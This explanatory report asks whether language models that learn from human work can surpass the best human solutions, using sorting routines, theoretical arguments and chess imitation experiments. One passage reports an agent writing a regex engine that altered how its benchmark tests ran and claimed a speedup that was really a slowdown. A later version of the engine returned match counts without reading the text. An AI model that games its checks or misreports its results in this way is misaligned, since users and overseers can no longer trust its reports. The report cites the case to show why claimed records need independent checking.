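# Can language models trained on past human work produce better solutions than humans have, and do they lack intuition?

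## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People wrote most of the text these models learn from. A common argument, called the ceiling claim in this report, is that because a model learns the patterns in existing human work, it can match that work but never exceed the best of it. People who make this argument often add that humans find new solutions by intuition and that language models have none.

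Sorting, which means putting items such as names or numbers in order, is a good example. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) point out in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that today's methods took decades of research. The public code a model learns from includes the standard sorting routines and many student copies of them. If the ceiling claim is right, a programmer who asks the model for a faster routine can get nothing better than the best one in that code. Whether the claim is right depends on what happens in training, whom or what the new routine has to beat, and what counts as new.

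### How a language model is made

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an explainer from If Anyone Builds It that argues against the ceiling claim, illustrates it with a medical report that breaks off just before the result of a patient's ammonia test. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent. The next word in the report is "normal", so the training procedure shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made "normal" more likely. It then repeats this for the next word and the next document, over an enormous body of text and code. The procedure compares the model's guess only with the word in the document, and nobody judges whether the guess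 was sensible medicine.

This is harder than it sounds, because the model has to guess a result that the doctor could read and write down. Older programs only counted which word had most often followed the last two or three, and the explainer's sample of one such program imitating Jane Austen stops making sense within a sentence. Still, pretraining uses only existing text.

Developers usually go on to train the model on chosen examples of good answers, which is imitation again with better material. Reinforcement learning is different. The model writes an answer of its own, something scores the answer, and the training procedure moves the parameters towards answers that scored well. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, researchers took an existing code model through both steps to make it write better kernels, small programs that do heavy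 arithmetic on graphics chips. They measured whether each kernel compiled, whether it gave correct results and how fast it ran. A running time is a fact about a machine, and quite possibly one that no person had ever written down. (Scores can also come from human raters, in which case the feedback is new but carries human taste with it.)

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. This lets it work through a problem in more steps, though it adds no new facts from outside. The model can also use tools. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run Python code, within a fixed limit on computing time, so that it could test its ideas before choosing one.

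A program built around a language model can also prompt it for many attempts. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of candidate programs, uses language models to propose changes to them, scores the results, and builds the next round from the best ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which borrows this design for a problem in combinatorics, stresses that the process involves no training on the target problem. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a very simple loop that fits in a single Python script and calls a model once per round.

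Pretraining and training on example answers draw on past work, most of it human. Reinforcement learning against a checker (a program that tests or scores an answer without knowing the right one in advance) adds feedback that no person wrote, as do running code and scoring repeated attempts. "A model trained on existing code" is therefore an incomplete description of a current system. The ceiling claim applies to such a system only if the later stages just bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

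### Three levels of "beyond human"

People say that a model "beats humans" at programming when they mean at least three different things.

The easiest human standard to beat is the typical programmer's. LeetCode, a website of practice problems, ranks each working submission by its speed against earlier ones. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024) found that working solutions from a small language model were faster on average than 73 percent of earlier submissions, most of which the study assumed people had written. A model could achieve this by reproducing a good textbook solution each time, so the result neither supports nor refutes the ceiling claim.

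A higher standard is to outperform the best individual working on the same problem with the same time limit. Programming contests allow this comparison, and Sakana AI reports that its agent finished ahead of all 804 human entrants in one of them. But that contest lasted four hours, and the best solution one person can find in that time may be much worse than what a whole field has worked out over decades.

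The highest standard is the human state of the art, the best solution anyone has recorded, however long it took to find. The ceiling claim is about this level, where the evidence needs the most care because someone has to establish what the record is.

A model can beat a widely used program without beating the best human solution. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a language model to sort four or five numbers. The model's strategy used the fewest possible swaps and close to the fewest possible comparisons, which was better than the routine built into GCC, a widely used compiler. But both minimums were already known from theory, so the model could at best match them. Compilers' built-in routines also aren't the fastest that people have written. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a specialist sorting library,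 lists the standard C++ sort among many slower alternatives.

The best-known case is AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) compared its routines with what they called state-of-the-art human benchmarks. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the human benchmark. Its routine for five numbers used 42, compared with 46, and for four numbers both used 28. Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The maintainers of a major C++ library adopted the new routines.

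Within weeks, Neri (2023) published two routines for sorting three numbers that were shorter than AlphaDev's, at 14 and 15 instructions, in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. He also included an ordinary C++ version that, in his measurements, ran 6 to 29 percent faster than AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and the machine. He doesn't claim the C++ version is original, because he thinks someone had very likely written it before. If he is right, AlphaDev's routine beat the benchmark its developers had chosen but was never the fastest in existence.

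The dispute about length comes from comparing programs written under different rules. Neri's short programs use a loop in one case and a lookup table in the other, along with instructions that AlphaDev's comparison did not cover. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) allowed only copying, comparing and conditional moves. Their search result matches the figure of 17 once the instructions that load and store the numbers are added. They also proved a minimum length for sorting four numbers, which seems to be the same 28 instructions at which AlphaDev and the benchmark tied. The tie therefore doesn't show a limit on AlphaDev's ability, because there was no shorter program to find.

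These results show that a machine can improve on a human benchmark, which was hardly in doubt, but they don't bear directly on language models. The ceiling claim concerns a machine that started from human work, and neither system did. AlphaDev's developers trained it from scratch, without human programs to imitate, and Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary search with no learning. That search ran on a notebook computer and found its routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev had.

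A program can also beat a record without having a new idea. In *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort*, Liu (2026) trained a small neural network (again not a language model) to search for better settings for Shellsort, an old sorting method whose speed depends on a list of whole numbers called gaps. The resulting list needed fewer operations on average than the two best human lists, but by less than 0.1 percent. A last round of tuning changed three numbers in the list and improved results by about 0.3 percent on a separate set of tasks, so it probably accounts for the whole lead. The preprint also offers a proof about the worst case of a slightly extended list, which would matter much more if it holds, but the proof is separate from the learned search.

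### Three parts of the claim

The ceiling claim and the charge about intuition bundle together several statements, and each calls for a different test.

One argument is that imitation cannot exceed its sources. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this argument and rejects it. According to the argument, a model could predict text entirely by modelling the people who wrote it, so it doesn't need knowledge or skill that people lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no text contains it and no model needs it to predict text. The post replies that people also type out things they did not produce, such as games between chess programs far stronger than any human, and that predicting those games perfectly would take more than human skill. The post concedes that this does not show that any model acquires the skill. The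 direct test is to train a model on sources of known strength and see whether it outscores the strongest.

The next statement is that joining known parts does not amount to a new solution. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a part. *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* (2025), a blog post, argues that nobody can verify the remixing charge until someone says how small the pieces are, since ordinary language also remixes existing words. Similarly, Ullrich and Hack's machine code routines use four kinds of instruction, so if an instruction is a part, every routine a person could write with them is also a recombination.

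AlphaDev's "swap move" is a harder case. At one step in sorting three numbers A, B and C, the standard method takes the smallest of the three. An earlier step has made sure that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's program takes the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues present the shortcut as a discovery. Its ingredients were all old, but it looks like a discovery if we count whole known routines as the parts. By contrast, *RankEvolve* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for ranking search results that outperformed the programs it started from, but their ideas were largely rediscoveries of well-studied ones. A fair test has to fix the size of the parts beforehand and then look for prior art, which is earlier published work that already contains the solution or its main idea.

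The remaining statement concerns intuition, which here means a quick judgement of what is true or worth trying. Such judgements are useful when there are too many options to check. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that their brute-force check for sorting three numbers involved roughly 10<sup>32</sup> possible programs, and the number grows steeply with program length, so a search needs some method for choosing which programs to try. People have often supplied that method. Ullrich and Hack, for example, wrote a rule of thumb into their search that favours half-finished programs with few possible orderings left to sort out. The word "intuition" has other meanings, but in this sense it can be tested by asking a model which approach will work before it can check anything, then comparing its guesses with those of experts and with chance.

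Whether a model can produce better solutions than humans have and whether it has intuition are separate questions. A model with little or no intuition might beat a record by generating a huge number of mediocre attempts and running them through a strict checker. Another might have excellent hunches but never improve on its sources.

### Why programming is the test case, and what a checker misses

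We can test whether a program is better than all earlier ones by running it, whereas in most fields such claims end in disagreement between judges. Ullrich and Hack's sorting routines only compare and move numbers, so a routine that correctly sorts every possible ordering of 1, 2 and 3 will sort any three numbers. There are six orderings to try for three numbers and 720 for six. Speed is harder to test, but Mankowitz and colleagues could measure it on 100 different machines.

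Many problems also have a best known solution to compare new ones with. The circle-packing project checked its solutions with an independent verifier and compared them with Packomania, a public table of the best known ways to pack circles. Where no such table exists, researchers can compare with the best published method. Baek did this for problems in managing stock, queues and product ranges, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the instances tested, even when it had to finalize its algorithm before receiving the instances.

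A record also helps show whether a model has merely memorised an answer. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed ruling out memorisation by requiring a system to invent an efficient sorting method without exposure to any human-written program. An ordinary language model would be ineligible because its pretraining data is full of such programs. But an answer that beats every recorded answer cannot be a copy of one of them. It could still be a copy of work that was never recorded, which is what Neri suspected of his fast routine.

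Scores can mislead, though. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol for a month to write a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the leading library on a respected set of speed tests. On tests the agent had not worked with, the engine was about ten times slower than the library, and some searches took too long to be worth waiting for. Luu then found that the agent had altered how the original tests ran. After he corrected this, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the library on those tests too. In a later version, one search returned a count of matches without reading the text. Luu warns that all these numbers are rough, but the reversal is large enough to hold even if they are well off. A claimed record is therefore weak evidence until someone other than the system that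 produced it has checked how the score was achieved.

Even an accurate score covers only what someone chose to measure. The evolved programs in *RankEvolve* were much more complex than the ones they started from, because the score didn't reward simplicity. A programmer who has to maintain such code might well prefer the slower original. A score can also leave out security. djbsort's documentation warns that building its code into other sorting libraries would speed them up without giving them its security or verified correctness.

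The score also doesn't measure the choice of problem. Before AlphaDev started, people at DeepMind decided that short sorting routines were worth improving, that machine instructions were the place to look, and that the task could become a game with points for correctness and speed. When researchers praise a colleague's intuition, much of what they mean is the ability to make decisions like these, and a system that is only given problems with a checker attached has not been tested on that ability.

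## Arguments that learning from past work sets a ceiling

Most people who defend the ceiling claim do so without testing any particular model. They start from how models learn and reason towards what models can never do. An argument of this kind fails if one of its premises is false, however many mistakes real models make. (Its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

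The fullest version comes from Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*. They are management researchers, and they wrote against the idea that AI will take over difficult decisions from people. They call AI "largely backward-looking and imitative". Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model treats a statement as true to the extent that its training text repeats it.
2. New knowledge often starts as a belief that the available evidence seems to rule out.
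3. People turn such a belief into knowledge by working out what causes what and then running experiments, which produce new data. A language model can do neither.
4. So a language model cannot produce new knowledge, apart from the occasional fluke.

To support the claim about repetition, they imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. If asked whether Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would repeat the view of Aristotle, Ptolemy and the textbooks, because far more texts supported that view than disputed it. It would also have no way to tell that Galileo's unpopular belief was true and the astronomer Tycho Brahe's popular astrology was false.

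Felin and Holweg's main historical case is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, that ostriches and emus can't fly at all, and that the heaviest fliers struggle to get off the ground. He concluded that human flight was impossible, and Lord Kelvin thought so too. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up. They call this kind of gap between belief and data a "data-belief asymmetry", and they think new knowledge depends on it.

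The Wrights' belief mattered because they acted on it, splitting the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, whereas the Wrights studied how birds hold their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case that turned out well, and that it is hard to know beforehand whether a belief that contradicts the data is ahead of its time or just wrong.

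The best reply accepts this history but denies that it rules out machines improving on past work. The Wrights needed a strong belief because every attempt cost them money and might have killed them. Someone who can test an idea in a second doesn't have to believe in it. If a program proposes 1,000 changes to a sorting routine and each has a one percent chance of helping, about ten will help, and running the code shows which ones. Even the Wrights' conviction only got them to build their wind tunnel, and they needed its measurements to learn that Lilienthal's figures were wrong.

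*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* responded in April 2024 to an early version of the paper. It argues that an experiment is a series of actions, so a model that can learn to predict a suitable next word might also learn to predict a suitable next action. It accepts that a model with no way to act on its surroundings cannot discover anything new about them. This limit matters little in programming, because a model that can run code can act on what it is studying.

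The review's other reply is weaker. It describes a test in which the model Claude 3 Sonnet was asked whether an ordinary table is conscious, and the answer was no. When the model was told to play a creative scientist who looks for unexpected theories, its output suggested that the table might have some faint form of awareness. Output therefore depends on the request as well as on how often the training text repeats a view, so Felin and Holweg's claim about repetition is too simple. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of telling Galileo from astrology, because anyone can produce an unorthodox claim and it takes evidence to identify a true one.

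Tests of whether language models can reason about causes have given conflicting results. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a set of causal questions built from text published after the tested models were released. The models did much worse on it than on older question sets, which suggests that they had mostly been reusing causal knowledge from their training text. By contrast, *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) cites a score of about 82 percent for GPT-4 on questions about what would happen if someone intervened, though it warns that the model may have recalled some of the answers. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

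*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that individual language models matched and sometimes beat the average scientist in the sample at building theories. The models also dropped their theories faster when new data came in. The paper counts this as a strength, but acknowledges that the models may simply have written a new theory each time. Given their argument about data-belief asymmetry, Felin and Holweg could count it as a weakness, because the Wrights succeeded by keeping theirs.

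Felin still holds this view in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays that grew out of a conference debate. He points to language models that University of Zurich researchers trained only on books and newspapers from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. He calls these models a test of the 1633 thought experiment and says they fail it, but he gives no questions, answers or scores. A fair test would have a 1913 model choose between rival ideas that later experiments settled, then compare its choices with those of scientists in 1913.

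His better evidence is Bonelli's finding that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools invested more in companies resembling past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large wins. If the argument is right, a tool that extrapolates from past outcomes should have this effect. But such a tool gets little feedback on an unusual choice because a start-up can take years to succeed or fail, whereas a programmer can time a new sorting routine immediately.

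Csaszar replies to Felin in the same collection that people also learn only from past experience, so if learning from the past ruled out new ideas, it would rule them out for everyone. Lakhani adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. Yet Csaszar accepts that AI cannot learn business strategy without a clear measure of success, which the field mostly lacks. Programming has such measures, so he and Felin disagree less about it than their essay titles suggest.

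Felin and Holweg say in a footnote that they are describing AI to date, and that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they consider unique to people. Their argument is about a language model that has had only pretraining. Only their point about choosing problems still applies to a system that also runs experiments. The Wrights, for example, had to work out for themselves that the problems to solve were lift, propulsion and steering.

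### A database fixed at the end of training

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created a widely used test of reasoning, gives a more technical argument in *Deep Learning with Python*. A trained model is a very large curve fitted to data, and its parameters stay fixed when people use it. He compares it to a database that can only return the patterns stored in it, or blends of them. On this view, a model works on problems that resemble its training data and fails on any that are new enough, even simple ones.

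Chollet's example is a trick question found on many web pages, which asks whether a kilo of steel is heavier than a kilo of feathers. They weigh the same. For some months after its release, ChatGPT also said the two weighed the same when people asked about ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers. Developers later fixed that case, but Chollet thinks such patches don't fix the underlying cause.

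*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) puts the same idea in geometric terms, claiming that a model's novelty is limited to "interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus". The convex hull of a set of points consists of all the weighted averages of those points. On this view, a model can only produce solutions that lie between known ones.

A fixed model isn't necessarily limited to retrieval. A pocket calculator's circuits are fixed too, but it correctly answers sums that nobody has ever typed in because its circuits carry out a procedure. Chollet knows this, and argues that training rarely finds the procedure. In his example, a model that has seen hundreds of thousands of sums gets most new ones right but keeps making mistakes, since it is guessing from similar examples.

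But that describes a model that has to give the whole answer at once. To add 4357 and 8936, Chollet's own example, a model that writes out its working can start with 7 + 6 = 13, write down 3 and carry 1. The next column gives 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Then 3 + 9 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1, and finally 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. The answer is 13,293. The model doesn't need to have seen this sum before, only the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying. Its parameters stay the same while the written working changes, and each step depends on the last.

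*The Novelty Horizon H_N* also claims that a model cannot plan or backtrack within a single pass, the calculation that produces the next piece of text. The same reply applies, because a long answer takes thousands of passes and the model can reject in a later pass what it wrote in an earlier one.

Reliability is still a problem. A model that gets each column right 99 percent of the time will get about 96 percent of four-digit sums right but only about 37 percent of hundred-digit sums. Chollet's argument is a good reason to expect errors on long, unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show that models can't produce correct answers outside their training data.

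Another difficulty with the geometric version is that a model can make correct predictions well outside its data. A straight line fitted to measurements taken between 0 and 10 will also give the correct value at 20 if the true relationship is a straight line. The worry is still reasonable, because very flexible curves often go badly wrong when people extend them like this. But finding out whether a particular model has learned a rule that holds beyond its examples requires testing the model, not just looking at the shape of the data.

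Chollet has revised his view of what current systems can do. His test, ARC, consists of small visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers won't help, and Felin and Holweg cited it as a challenge that language models could not meet. When OpenAI's o3 model scored well on it in December 2024, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and guessed that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that model's score on the original version of the test as 97.5 percent. Developers have had years to train models on similar puzzles, so high scores now are weaker evidence of adaptation than they would once have been, but they still don't fit the view that a model can't solve a problem unless it has stored the answer.

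The book still describes models as databases but says that they cannot build new programs "on their own" while working on a problem. This qualification limits the argument to models working alone and leaves open what they can do inside a system that searches for solutions and tests them.

### Where new explanations come from

A third argument is older than language models. The philosopher Karl Popper held that people form theories by guessing and then look for errors in their guesses, rather than deriving theories from observations. The physicist David Deutsch applies this view to AI in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012).

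Any set of observations fits more than one theory. If the numbers so far are 1, 2 and 4, the next could be 8, because each number doubles the last, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. Nothing in the data shows which rule is right, let alone why it holds. So, the argument goes, an explanation has to come from a guess that goes beyond the data. If training a language model only fits it to data, the model will never have an explanation that people hadn't already put into words.

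Deutsch gives the example that for decades, every year he saw written down began with 19. He was not surprised when that stopped, because he knew how calendars work. If he had relied only on a tally of past dates, he would have expected the next year to begin with 19 too.

The simplest version of the argument is that a computer can only choose what people have written most often, which gives nothing new, or choose at random. Random choice would eventually produce good ideas, as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce *Macbeth*, but they would be lost among countless useless ones. People can somehow spot promising ideas, but nobody has a theory of how they do it that a programmer could write down.

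For programming problems, a checker can reject programs that fail even if no one can say what good ideas have in common. This is close to Popper's own account of how knowledge grows, with the model producing guesses and the checker refuting the wrong ones.

A checker alone is not enough, though. Even at a billion programs a second, checking every possible program for sorting three numbers would take about three million billion years. The guesses have to be far better than random, and past work helps with that. A programmer who has read a lot of code is more likely to propose a program that works, and the same could be true of a model, even when the program it proposes is new.

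Training also involves more than fitting data. Felin and Holweg themselves observe that developers choose a model's structure, training text and scoring method, and that each choice amounts to a small theory about what matters. These choices lead a model to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Even if these choices are poor, the way a model continues 1, 2, 4 always depends on them as well as on the data.

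People seem to learn differently from language models. By Felin and Holweg's figures, a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while a large language model of early 2024 trained on around 13 trillion pieces of text, roughly 350,000 times as much. Children must bring something to language that lets them learn from so little. However, a learner that needs far more text can still become very good.

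McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) similarly argues that although people describe breakthroughs in text, it doesn't follow that anyone can mine text for the next one. This is right about mining text, but it applies much less to a system that can also test its guesses.

Deutsch argues that a computer can in principle do anything a brain does, including create knowledge, and that a mistaken theory of where knowledge comes from has held AI researchers back. His argument does show that passing a test and explaining something are different achievements. A sorting routine can correctly sort all six orderings of three numbers without anyone knowing why it works. A working routine is enough to beat the human state of the art, but someone who asks whether a model can have a new idea may reasonably want the explanation too.

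### A formula with a maximum of 0.25

Researchers who study creativity usually require a creative product to be both new and useful. In 2025 David Cropley, who works on creativity in engineering, turned this into a calculation for language models. He defined creativity as novelty multiplied by effectiveness, with each on a scale from 0 to 1, and tied both to the probability *p* that the model gives to the next word. A probable word suits its context, so effectiveness is *p*. A probable word is also unsurprising, so novelty is 1 − *p*. Creativity is then

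*C* = *p*(1 − *p*) = ¼ − (*p* − ½)².

The squared part can never be negative, so *C* has a maximum of 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is one half. Cropley concluded that language models can reach about the level of an average person but not that of an expert.

The algebra is correct, but the probability of a word doesn't measure how useful or novel a solution is. Suppose a model writes a program of 200 words and symbols and gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole program is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or about 7 in 10 billion. If the formula were applied to the whole program, its novelty would be almost 1 and its effectiveness almost 0, even if it ran perfectly. Any other long program would score about the same, including one that every textbook contains in slightly different words.

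Applying the formula word by word doesn't help, because renaming a variable can make a program much less probable without changing the idea in it. Conversely, a new method may consist almost entirely of predictable steps. AlphaDev's shortcut for sorting three numbers changed only one step of the routine, so it would barely affect an average over the steps.

The formula's limit applies to human authors as well as language models. A model can assign a probability to each word of a text that a person wrote, and *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25 for those words either.

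Anyone can measure a program's effectiveness directly by running it. If the program passes every test, its effectiveness is 1 regardless of how probable its words are, and if a careful search for prior art then gives it a novelty of 0.9, the product is 0.9. Cropley's formula does describe a real trade-off in unfiltered output. When a user raises the temperature, so that the model picks improbable words more often, the text becomes more unusual and usually gets worse. But that trade-off only limits a system that has to accept whatever it writes.

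### Whether predicting people can take more skill than they have

Most of the replies so far depend on giving a model something beyond pretraining, such as a way to run code. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the If Anyone Builds It website accompanies, argue that predicting human text does not limit a model to human ability, even in principle. The Alignment Forum post with the typed-out chess games makes the same argument.

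*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws they follow. In the example, an AI is trained on texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each new entry in his journal. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but it occasionally reverses direction for a while. Training would reinforce anything inside the AI that helped it predict these reversals. To predict what Brahe would write, the AI would have to understand the planets better than he did.

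This thought experiment is set only 32 years before Felin and Holweg's, but it has the opposite result because the training text is different. People who wrote about whether the Earth moves recorded their opinions, and a model that predicts those opinions well will reproduce their mistakes. Brahe's journal recorded the positions of Mars, which his opinions did not affect. A collection of code contains both kinds of text, since it includes programmers' good and bad habits as well as test results and running times.

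The argument that imitation can never exceed its source is logically wrong, but it is less certain whether training produces the extra skill. Felin and Holweg note that astronomers could predict the positions of the planets very accurately while believing that everything circled the Earth. An AI could therefore predict the observations in Brahe's journal well using the Earth-centered system and never arrive at the true one. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, and that language models in early 2025 did not seem able to surpass their teachers in general. A later note on the same page adds that models have since begun to do new mathematical work.

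Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and went on to beat the best players. AlphaGo shows that a system can start from human examples and surpass them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because it also played against itself and searched ahead before each move.

A middle view holds that imitation can in principle go past human ability but in practice levels off near it. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, so as the match gets closer, there is less left to gain. The model can also do only a limited amount of calculation in each pass. A person may have spent a week on a result that takes up one line, and a model that must predict the line straight away can't redo that work. On this view, improvement between generations of models would slow around human level unless developers added something other than imitation.

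A ceiling at human level seems the most plausible account of pretraining alone, though "human level" is vague because human experts specialise. A model that matched each specialist in their own field would know more than any person alive, but might still not beat any human record. People also make different mistakes, so a model that learned what they have in common could be more consistent than any of them. Researchers have studied this possibility mathematically and in small experiments.

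The middle view depends mostly on what developers do after pretraining. Hullman, another contributor to the collection by Chatterji and colleagues, doubts that this will be enough to produce radically new ideas. She points out that the usual methods, including reinforcement learning, aren't designed to move a model far from what it learned in pretraining, because a model that moves too far tends to become unstable. If she is right, later training would make a model better at finding good answers close to existing work, but not ones far from it.

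## Theorems and small experiments on models that only imitate

Millions of people of unknown skill wrote the text a language model is trained on, so it is hard to tell whether the model has outdone the best of them. Researchers have therefore studied smaller models that learn from sources of known skill. These models get no score for their answers and can't test them, so any improvement over the sources has to come from imitation itself.

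### The ceiling claim as a theorem

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines what it would mean for an imitator to beat its sources. In its setting, *k* experts answer questions, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An expert's skill is their average reward on a set of test questions.

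Each question in the training data goes to one expert, picked at random. The data includes the questions and answers, but not the rewards or which expert gave which answer.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the model learns perfectly from unlimited data. It then gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) [*f*<sub>1</sub>(*y*|*x*) + … + *f<sub>k</sub>*(*y*|*x*)]

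If the model's average reward is higher than the best expert's, they call the result transcendence.

Their Proposition 1 shows that a model can't outperform the best expert it learned from if it answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If three experts get 40, 50 and 60 percent of the questions right, the model gets 50 percent right.

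This result is a precise version of the ceiling claim, and it is stronger than the usual one because the model only matches the average expert. A bigger model or more data wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes perfect learning. But the proof also assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the experts did and that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and real systems can violate both assumptions.

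### Picking the most probable answer

The usual way to break the condition about frequencies is to lower the temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each answer with the probability it learned. At a lower temperature τ, the program that runs the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent become about 69 and 31 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and about 98 and 2 percent at 0.1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but near zero it has the same effect.)

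According to Proposition 2, a low enough temperature makes the model beat every expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat every expert. Whether lowering the temperature works therefore depends on whether the experts' most common answers are better than the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, not a majority.

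Suppose 100 programmers are each asked which of 11 sorting routines is fastest on a given machine, and each is right half the time. Their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other ten routines, so each of those gets 5 percent of the answers. A model trained to imitate these answers is also right half the time at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the most common answer, so it is right every time and beats all 100 programmers, although nothing in its training marked any answer as correct.

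The experts don't need to be good on average. In another of the paper's cases, each expert knows one field and guesses in all the others. With ten such experts and 20 possible answers, the right answer gets 10 percent from the expert who knows it and 4.5 percent from the other nine guessing, for a total of 14.5 percent. Each wrong answer gets 4.5 percent. The most probable answer is therefore right in every field, while each expert is right on only 14.5 percent of questions spread evenly over the fields.

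Now suppose the programmers are still right half the time, but their wrong answers are all the same, perhaps because a popular textbook recommends the wrong routine. The right and wrong answers each have a probability of 50 percent, so lowering the temperature doesn't help. If the programmers were right only 49 percent of the time, lowering it to zero would make the model wrong every time. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model from 1633 has this problem, so a lower temperature would make it repeat the majority's mistake more consistently.

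Finally, suppose there is a twelfth routine, faster than the other 11, that nobody has written. The experts never give it, so its average probability is zero, and zero raised to any power is still zero. A real model gives every possible text some small probability, but lowering the temperature makes a small probability smaller. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

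A model that only imitates people could still beat them all on a long solution by avoiding their occasional mistakes. Suppose a program takes 200 steps and a good programmer gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a flawless program is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 28,500, so if 1,000 people have tried, probably none of them has written one. A model that took the most common choice at every step could write one. This can only happen where such mistakes keep people from a better solution. Specialists have already checked short sorting routines many times, so beating the record there takes a step that most people wouldn't choose.

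### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. The records contained the moves and result of each game as text, but no board, rules or player ratings.

Three chess models learned only from games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, on weak settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

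At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first model at about 1,450. Even that lower figure is a large gain, 450 points above the strongest players in the model's training games. On this kind of scale, a player with that lead is expected to score more than 90 percent against the weaker player. The gain appeared only at low temperatures, as the propositions predict.

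To see where the gain came from, the researchers had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8 to about 40 percent. The improvement came mostly from a few positions, and in some of them it was more than 5 percentage points. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best more often, in 30 percent of cases, up from 23 percent. Their explanation is that a weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a blunder is rarely the most common move.

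The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not diverse enough. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The stronger players in the data may all miss the same good plans, and voting can't correct an error they share. Consistent with this, players' moves in common positions varied most in the games capped at 1,000 and least in those capped at 1,500.

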